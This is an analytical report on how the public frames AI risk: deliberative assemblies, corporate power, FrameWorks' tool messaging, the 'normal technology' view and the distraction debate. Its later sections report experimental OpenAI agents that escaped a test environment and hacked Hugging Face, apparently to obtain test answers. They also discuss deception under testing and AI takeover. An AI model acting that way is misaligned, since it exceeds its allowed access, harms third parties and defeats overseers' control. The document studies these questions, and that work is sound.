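The large European public deliberations of 2026 dealt with AI only indirectly. *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that about 150 people from across the European Union finished three months of discussion on 21 November and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. Their subject was the health of democracy, and technology was one theme among several. The Commission has promised to use the recommendations in its work, but that promise commits it to very little. The Brussels regional government invited about 65 residents to an assembly that autumn on fair and sustainable digital technology. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes how experts from a local AI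 institute advised the residents, whose recommendations go to the regional government.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, goes further and proposes putting community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its organisers held events in Geneva in July 2026 and then sent recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

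In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that slogans will not slow dangerous AI, but that a citizens' assembly could, if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly would answer the consent problem better than a vote in one country, but its independence from governments would leave it without police, courts or inspectors. In 2021, organisers of a global assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen by lot and presented their declaration at that year's UN summit, where no government had to respond.

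### Concentrated corporate power

Many people who object to the lack of consent also object to who is making the decisions. In this version, the problem is that a few very rich people and companies control a technology that affects everybody, the cause is weak government, and the remedy is to limit the power of those people and companies.

The strongest evidence of its appeal comes from Britain. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) analysed a YouGov survey from December 2025 with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. One question asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and encouraging business and engineers to drive growth. 63.5% chose reining in billionaires, and 27.1% chose encouraging business.

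| Voters for | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green Party | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservatives | 47% | 49% |

Stone concludes that no other framing in the survey bridged the gap between the Greens, on the left, and Reform UK, on the populist right. He advises campaigners to describe AI regulation as a way of "reining in billionaire tech power". But the survey options, as he reports them, do not mention AI or regulation. The results show that many Reform voters dislike powerful billionaires, but not that describing an AI law this way would win their support. A better test would describe the same AI bill in several ways to different people.

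Asked who would benefit most from AI, 68% of survey respondents chose the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10% chose working and middle-class people. A focus-group participant called Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Yet 80% of respondents did not trust the British government to control AI. Independent regulators were the most popular institution in the survey, with approval 26 points higher than disapproval. An independent body, whether a regulator or an assembly, is therefore a more natural remedy than a minister.

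Concern about concentrated power can also unite people who agree on almost nothing else. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to "amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories included Nate Soares, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a founder of the movement to accelerate AI. They signed shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). Soares can sign because he believes the warning that AI could escape human control, and Verdon can sign without believing it because the statement attributes the warning to Anthropic.

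Limiting corporate power could reduce or increase existential risk, depending on the method. Inspectors with the authority to stop a training run would help. Breaking one laboratory into five could increase the risk by adding to the rivalry that the competition premise describes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman defend that rivalry on the grounds that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the laboratories would agree on these limits, which again leaves the initiative with the companies. The Pro-Human declaration opposes both AI monopolies and a race to superintelligence. These demands are compatible if a prohibition comes first, because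 companies could then compete to build limited tools.

The corporate-power framing also tends to leave out misalignment. Someone who fears that billionaires will use AI to rule everyone else assumes that the AI will do what the billionaires want. If the existential-risk argument is right, the billionaires could lose control too.

### Consent, deliberation and the five premises

The Statement's preamble relies on the capability premise, since it cites companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within a decade. The Statement's safety condition assumes that developers cannot yet satisfy it, which is the misalignment premise, and its objection to a "rush" brings in competition. The Statement lists loss of control and extinction among people's concerns but does not mention power-seeking. A speaker who talks only about public participation need not rely on any of these premises.

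Irreversibility is the strongest reason to seek consent in advance. Voters usually judge a policy after they have seen its results, and can remove the government that chose it. This works only if voters are still there and still in charge, so asking for consent after a permanent mistake is useless. Consent could lose its value even before a catastrophe, because a system good at strategy and persuasion could influence the people whose permission its developers need. Gradual disempowerment would also weaken consent if people voted against AI systems only after the economy had come to depend on them.

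Deliberation helps much less with misalignment. An assembly can decide whose values a system should follow, and the Anthropic experiment shows that ordinary people can write sensible principles, but the misalignment premise concerns whether the system will follow them. A constitution supported by 95% of humanity would not protect against a system that learned to imitate obedience during training. Public participation could still help indirectly if an assembly demanded evidence of control before release rather than accepting a list of good intentions.

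A public could also say yes to a fatal risk, even if every voter understood it. Suppose that a voter expects to live 10 more years, but would live 40 if superintelligence produced new medicines. If the voter counts only years of their own life, the gamble is worth taking whenever

(1 − p) × 40 > 10

where p is the chance that the system kills everyone immediately. This voter would accept any risk below 75%. Children would lose far more, and people not yet born have no vote at all. The Statement's answer is to require scientific agreement as well, so that public enthusiasm alone could not lift the prohibition. That works on paper. In practice, voters who badly wanted the medicines could elect politicians who would drop the scientific condition.

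Deliberation could also be too slow. Ireland took more than a year to get from an assembly's vote to a referendum, on a question people had argued about for decades. Paul Christiano's warning of a takeover concerned the next three years. How much the delay matters depends on what developers are allowed to do in the meantime. If they can continue until the public objects, the companies decide while the public deliberates. Under the Statement's rule they would have to wait, and the prohibition would stay in place if the public was slow, divided or confused.

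Some people regard public refusal as a safeguard in itself, because it takes no technical knowledge and works even if nobody ever solves alignment. Refusal has stopped an expensive technology before. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, and it never opened.

A refusal can be a mistake, and Austria afterward burned coal that it might not have needed. The more serious problem for AI is that a country can refuse a technology only within its own borders. Czechoslovakia opened its Dukovany nuclear power station near the Austrian border in 1985, and Austrians had no vote on it.

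## AI as a tool that people control

Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that tests how campaigners should talk about social problems, found that many people think AI more or less runs itself. People who think this have little reason to vote on AI or attend an assembly about it. The researchers wanted to replace this view with one in which AI is a tool, people make the important decisions about it, and its harms come from those decisions and from an unequal society. In this framing, the powerful are responsible, and the remedy is regulation in the public interest.

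FrameWorks designed this framing and published its methods, so outsiders can check the evidence behind its advice. Most other framings of AI grew out of speeches, lawsuits and headlines.

### Four assumptions about AI

Pollsters ask what people think of a policy. FrameWorks looks for the assumptions people reason from, which it calls mindsets, and one person can hold several that conflict. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes four that Americans bring to AI:

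- Technology exists to make life easier, so AI is basically a good thing.
- AI and humanity are opponents, and AI will take people's jobs and make them lazier.
- AI is a consumer product, a luxury that some can afford and others can't.
- AI is objective, so if it does harm, some bad actor must have misused it.

FrameWorks regards all four as obstacles. People who think of AI as a gadget overlook the scoring systems that public agencies use in the background. Those who blame bad actors are more interested in catching criminals than in regulating an industry. The idea of AI as humanity's opponent is the closest to a warning of extinction. FrameWorks objects to it because it draws attention away from the people who build the technology.

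The team then required its new messages to explain what AI is, show how people are involved in it, explain how bias gets into it, and build support for open development and regulation. A message therefore counted as effective if it moved people towards views that FrameWorks already held. Campaigns are normally designed this way, but a message can be effective in this sense without being accurate.

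### How FrameWorks tested its messages

In December 2022 the researchers interviewed 50 people over Zoom, before and after showing them comparisons for AI. The comparisons included an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game.

A pilot survey of 250 people tested five definitions of AI. Participants rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of the definitions and rated the same statements again. Their answers moved in the direction FrameWorks wanted, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. But because everyone read a definition, the pilot cannot separate the effect of reading one from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

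Six online groups of six people then discussed definitions, values and examples for two hours each in August 2023. A second round of 50 interviews in August 2024 tested messages about power and about AI's effects on people.

The strongest evidence comes from three survey experiments with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 US adults from paid online panels. The researchers randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or, as a control group, to go straight to the questions. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

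The dates in FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement cannot all be right. The supplement says that testing ran from December 2022 to August 2024, but it also says that the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, which would mean the first survey started before testing did. It says that the August 2023 groups helped refine messages for the surveys, but by those dates the surveys had already ended in March. The conflicts disappear if the surveys ran a year later than stated, from July 2023 to March 2024, though that is only a guess. Either way, the last fieldwork took place in August 2024.

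The supplement reports these effects for the messages that FrameWorks went on to recommend:

| Message | Belief | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| People work on AI at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI learns from biased data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3% each |
| AI learns from biased data (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
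| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

These are small changes, measured moments after people read the message. The percentages are probably points on the 100-point scale. In the largest survey, 14 messages and a control group shared 3,379 people, or about 225 each. If individual scores typically varied by 20 points, chance alone could easily produce a gap between two groups of up to

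1.96 × 20 × √(2 / 225) ≈ 3.7 points

Several of the effects are no bigger than that, and FrameWorks itself classes some of them as marginal. The number of comparisons is another reason for doubt. The study tested 14 messages on five sets of questions, which makes 70 comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if no message had any effect. The supplement describes no correction for this.

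The surveys also asked about policies, including independent audits and a federal department for AI, but none of the published graphs shows an effect on support for any of them. People can believe that AI needs humans without supporting a law to regulate it. FrameWorks tells campaigners that talking about power increases support for regulation, but the published evidence for this comes mainly from interviews in which people who had read about power then suggested regulation.

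### The recommended message

FrameWorks advises campaigners to first define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. They should then say that AI is not aware or conscious as humans are, describe the people who choose its data, design it and use its results, and appeal to justice with a concrete example of harm. The order matters because people who hear only that AI is unlike humans may conclude that it is free of human error.

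This advice suits the systems FrameWorks mostly had in mind. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the program ranked the Black patients as less in need. People had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and they could change it. FrameWorks uses a similar example but gets the effect backwards, saying that lower spending caused the software to label Black patients "high risk".

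FrameWorks counts reduced fear of an AI takeover as a benefit of the message. Some participants had said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they were "seemingly reassured", and the conversation moved away from what FrameWorks calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". This evidence comes from the groups and interviews, which had no control group. The survey had no questions about takeover or extinction.

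FrameWorks did ask in its surveys whether AI can develop a consciousness, and scored agreement as a misconception. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI with subjective experience existed at 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. FrameWorks's message therefore matches expert opinion about current systems, but it also marked people wrong for thinking that this could change.

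*Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a FrameWorks Institute toolkit, tells campaigners not to describe AI as having "its own intentions, motivations, or agency". It also names "techno-dystopia" and techno-optimism as two unproductive storylines. The toolkit came out in August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed scholarly account of AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people and institutions stayed in charge. FrameWorks advises people on how to describe AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor also predict what will happen with it.

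People who see AI as a tool expect its effects to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. Headlines about rapid progress can be true even if only the invention is quick. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people.

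Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they deny that this leads to a loss of control. That would require capable systems to gain a great deal of power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a system from gaining that power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from gaining the power, with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security rule that a system should have access only to what its task requires. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

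They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that it won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, the irreversibility premise is much weaker, because it relies partly on that skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the misalignment premise by arguing that organisations test technology on unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. They consider deception, where a system behaves well only while people are testing it, "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that better AI also makes it easier to detect.

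*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they took that chance seriously until further measurements ruled out an impact. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. It also disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment.

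### What happened in 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a test, behaved rather like the robot in the shop. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the failure was discovered while the damage was still repairable, and that OpenAI then strengthened its containment, as their account predicts. Properly limiting the agents' access from the test environment, an ordinary computer security measure, would have stopped them.

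But their account also relies on organisations responding promptly to small failures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found warning signs from two months before the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour.

A bigger difficulty is that the agents in this attack were experimental, as was the one in the Medicare breach. *AI as Normal Technology* places the risks mainly in the use of AI products, not in their development, so slow adoption is reassuring on its account. But a hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new system does nothing to slow down an agent that reaches the internet from a laboratory.

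Narayanan and others had been refining the essay's view before the attack became public. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they helped write, which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, is the published version of a talk he gave in Seoul about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In it, he said their framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, the process I. J. Good described in which AI builds better AI. He takes this possibility seriously but is not "particularly losing sleep over it".

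That condition matters because someone who expects recursive self-improvement soon could accept everything Narayanan says about electricity and still expect a catastrophe. He was still defending the normal-technology view in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), whose title fairly summarizes his argument.

### Does calling AI an agent mislead people?

People who investigate companies support FrameWorks's advice to avoid describing AI as an agent. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such words hide how the systems work and can thwart investigations. An investigator who studies what the model did but ignores the environment in which managers placed it risks helping the company defend itself. In its reply to the California lawsuit, OpenAI called misalignment an industry-wide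 challenge, which lends some support to the paper's argument.

Other critics object to more of the vocabulary. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of rogue minds and talk of utopia use the same broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) rejects the term "artificial intelligence" because it makes unrelated technologies, such as protein prediction, chess programs and automatic transcription, sound like one product. This objection also applies to FrameWorks, whose definition of the term covers both a program that scores patients and an agent that breaks into servers.

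Still, an investigator has to describe what happened. *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, reports OpenAI's account that the agent broke out "in pursuit of its assigned objective". That description doesn't attribute feelings to the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess program's next move is to treat it as wanting to protect its queen. This doesn't require believing that the program is conscious, and a player who refuses to consider its goals will probably lose. An engineer building a test environment should likewise ask what an agent might do to get its answers.

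Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. They find no strong evidence that current AI has intentions in the fuller, human sense. Using their term, a speaker can deny that AI is conscious and still say that it pursues goals, which is hard to do while following FrameWorks's advice.

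Seeing a mind where there isn't one causes problems, such as misplaced trust in a chatbot, but failing to see one that is there can be worse. Freire and colleagues describe Justin Barrett's theory that humans evolved to see agents too readily because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than the reverse. Which mistake is worse with AI depends on what the system can do. Seeing a mind that isn't there is probably the bigger problem with a program that recommends films, but probably not with one that can get into other people's computers.

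Calling a system an agent doesn't have to excuse its maker either. In many places the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, because people know a tiger may do things its keeper never intended. Nguyen and colleagues are right to ask who chose the test environment. Investigators also need to know what the agents were trying to achieve in that environment to judge whether a new environment is safer.

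### The premises this framing denies

The consumer-protection and public-consent framings mostly leave out the argument for existential risk, whereas the tool framing contradicts parts of it. FrameWorks and the normal-technology view contradict different parts.

| Premise | FrameWorks's messages | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mostly denied: AI finds patterns, and the surveys treat humanlike reasoning as a misconception | Capabilities keep rising, but superintelligence as usually described is incoherent and the effects are slow |
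| Misalignment | Left out: the problem is biased data and unjust purposes | Accepted for everyday failures, "speculative" for catastrophes |
| Power-seeking | Denied: AI has no intentions or agency of its own | Denied as a serious threat: badly behaved systems fail early and never get much power |
| Irreversibility | Denied by implication: people can redesign AI | Denied: society has many layers of defence |
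| Competition | Partly present, as companies putting profit first | Accepted for companies, but regulation can stop a race |

FrameWorks rejects power-seeking on the weakest grounds. It tells people that AI isn't conscious and that humans work on it at every stage, and it expects them to conclude that humans control it. That conclusion can be false even if both statements are true. In 1957, for example, 26 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil, reportedly after a beekeeper removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives. People had imported the bees, designed the project and made the mistake, so it was clear who was responsible, but nobody could get the bees back. Their hybrid descendants reached Texas in 1990.

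Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, because they explain how people would keep control and make predictions that could turn out wrong. They also admit that their remedies could do harm if their view is mistaken. They oppose restricting who can build powerful AI because they think this concentrates power and deprives defenders of good tools. They favour wide access, including open models that anyone can download and change, but concede that this risks "unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and the disagreement over access shows why. Some of their other proposals, such as incident reporting and stronger cyber defences, would help whichever view is right.

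FrameWorks's policies could help too. In its first survey, FrameWorks asked people whether they would support halting the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent assessment was complete and "all concerns are addressed". This conditional pause is in some ways stricter than the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, since it would apply to use as well as development. The assessment would cover human rights and fundamental freedoms. If the existential-risk argument is right, the assessment would also have to test what a system does when something blocks it from reaching its goal. Assessors who had learned from FrameWorks that AI has no aims of its own might not think to run that test.

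## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

FrameWorks thinks that fears of an AI takeover draw attention away from the people who build AI. Other critics go further and argue that talk of a future catastrophe leaves the public and lawmakers with less time for the harm AI is doing now. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, doesn't depend on whether the existential-risk argument is right. Discussing a real danger can still take time that people needed for other problems, and discussing an imaginary one does little harm if they would otherwise have spent the time on leisure.

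### The charge, and how distraction would work

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, distanced themselves from the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They said the letter engaged in "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and gathering power. They also objected that describing software as a being shifts the blame from its builders to the software.

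They want regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs and holds them responsible for what their systems produce. They also want the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and the moderators who develop PTSD from filtering a model's output. If the existential-risk argument is right, disclosure would help outsiders look for the causes of misalignment, though publishing a model's design would also help rivals copy it.

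Gebru and colleagues said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This is a little unfair, because the letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and they supported its proposal to watermark synthetic media. But a pause on training the next model would not have helped a moderator who was already ill. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four (not the Melanie Mitchell who rejects the misalignment premise), called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

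*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, explains how the distraction might work. Governments that believe AI will be all-powerful compete to have it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. Executives who issue the warnings also become the experts everybody consults, while other communities go unheard. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that politicians can point to distant risks to cover their failure to deal with present ones. His *Blog update* (2024) puts distraction first in a series on the harms of trying to prevent existential catastrophe, while granting that such efforts also have important benefits.

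Much of the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction relies on the charge that the warnings hype AI by making it look more powerful than it is. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that too many AI papers come from corporate laboratories or academic groups that depend on industry money. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) doubts that most signatories of the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, since executives who thought so "should immediately shut down their data centres". That test is too strict because it ignores competition, which Dario Amodei cites to defend Anthropic.

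Parts of the hype charge have also become weaker. AI agents that broke into other companies' computers were a speculative risk in 2023, but by the end of 2026 they were a present harm and had led to lawsuits. The complaint about who pays for the research is as strong as it was.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the complaints into a short argument:

- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
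- Premise 2: If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
- Conclusion: It distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, the team asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
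|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and civil society | Probably not; they already had power and resources | It could, if they resist regulation |
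| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Little evidence; Google withdrew an image generator over present failures | Unlikely; OpenAI allegedly tried to stop staff reporting risks to regulators at all | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Evidence against: California passed laws on deepfakes | Evidence against: its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

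The timing supports Swoboda and colleagues on investment, because ChatGPT had given investors a reason to spend before the warnings of 2023 appeared. But a lack of evidence that talk of extinction increases investment doesn't show that it has no effect. Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI is slight evidence that it does.

Swoboda and colleagues' account of the executives is weaker. They compare AI companies with tobacco and energy companies, which also dominated debates about their own products. But they acknowledge that those companies played down the dangers. The comparison therefore explains why AI executives have influence, but not why some of them use it to warn about extinction.

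Critics say the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. The licences Altman proposed would favour established companies, and a rule that applies only to future systems costs companies nothing today. The best test so far is SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies spread fear of extinction to get such laws.

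Executives also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit for focusing on existential risk. A company that wants to avoid rules on either present harms or existential risk can say that the other matters more.

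In Swoboda and colleagues' last example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the deepfake laws and vetoed SB 1047, the catastrophe bill, in the same month. Although the bill failed, the example doesn't show that it took no attention away from present harms, because legislators had spent months on it.

They also reject premise 2, because attention is not always a fixed quantity and people who fear extinction often support rules for current systems. But they concede that there may be some distraction. For example, a person worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which a person worried about superintelligence may consider useless. They leave out Nature's point about rivalry between nations and Gebru and colleagues' point about blame, so even refuting all four effects would not fully answer the critics.

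Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the team was partly judging a complaint about one member's employer. Readers can check the evidence, but the team chose the examples, most of which are American and date from 2023 and 2024.

### Three experiments on individual concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the hypothesis that concerns what individuals worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the data.

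Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not explain the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study measured capability, meaning whether AI could cause each outcome, but its question mixed this with how likely AI was to cause it. The second study therefore used separate questions for how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study measured capability, likelihood and impact to check the earlier results.

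The existential headlines made people take existential risks more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the change.

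| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

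Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce it. Working back from that study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true change in perceived impact probably lies within

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely, at least among the Americans in that sample. The two results are further apart than chance would usually put them. The design had changed as well, because people in the second study rated one statement of each kind and people in the third rated all of them. The drop deserves another test, but it is thin evidence for distraction.

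In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if the existential statements described anything like extinction. Some participants may have been rating how much an issue troubled them.

The main weakness of the experiments is that a person can rate every danger 8 out of 10, so the ratings don't show how people divide limited attention among risks. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks in the first two studies, which does force a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Another weakness is that participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

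In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Emma Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes much further and treats the study's experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the post makes a good point in noting that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media, so any bias of hers would probably have worked against the study's result.

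### News, research money and legislators' time

Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for hearings, so distraction is more plausible there than in people's answers to a survey. Distraction could mean that present harms get a smaller share of the coverage of AI, or that they get less coverage in total. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year about AI, 80 of them on present harms, and after a wave of extinction warnings it runs 200, of which 110 are on present harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 55%, but readers see 30 more stories about them, so a falling share would not by itself show that present harms had lost attention.

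*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how common each kind of risk was in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model extracted 47,731 mentioned negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and, last, environmental risks.

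Extinction therefore did not dominate the news, even in a period that included the pause letter and the extinction statement. But the evidence is incomplete, because the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. A total for nearly three years could also hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction did dominate coverage. Counting also gives a paragraph on page 12 the same weight as a front-page story.

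Experts' concerns are also spread across many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to pick the three risks from a list of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often (26.8%), followed by centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 3/24, or 12.5%, so even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. The five-year limit makes experts less likely to pick dangers they expect to come later.

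Talk of extinction has not obviously drawn research money away from present harms. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than its three previous grants to the group combined. In November, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction debate. Money from people worried about extinction has even paid for criticism of the argument for existential risk. Thorstad thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, for funding a paper that disputes mathematical arguments for the power-seeking premise.

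Researchers' time is harder to measure than grants. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to Nature's editorial, mentions a Washington Post article on how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". A doctoral student can write only one thesis, so a student considering both extinction risk and present harms has to choose between them.

The influence of extinction warnings is clearest in politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after the Center for AI Safety published it. The following year, Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047. At the British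 summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered catastrophe-related subjects, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

These examples show that the warnings reached policymakers, but not that present harms got less attention as a result. Bareis and colleagues criticise the existential-risk argument, and at least one of their examples is doubtful. They say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen has listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, and Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

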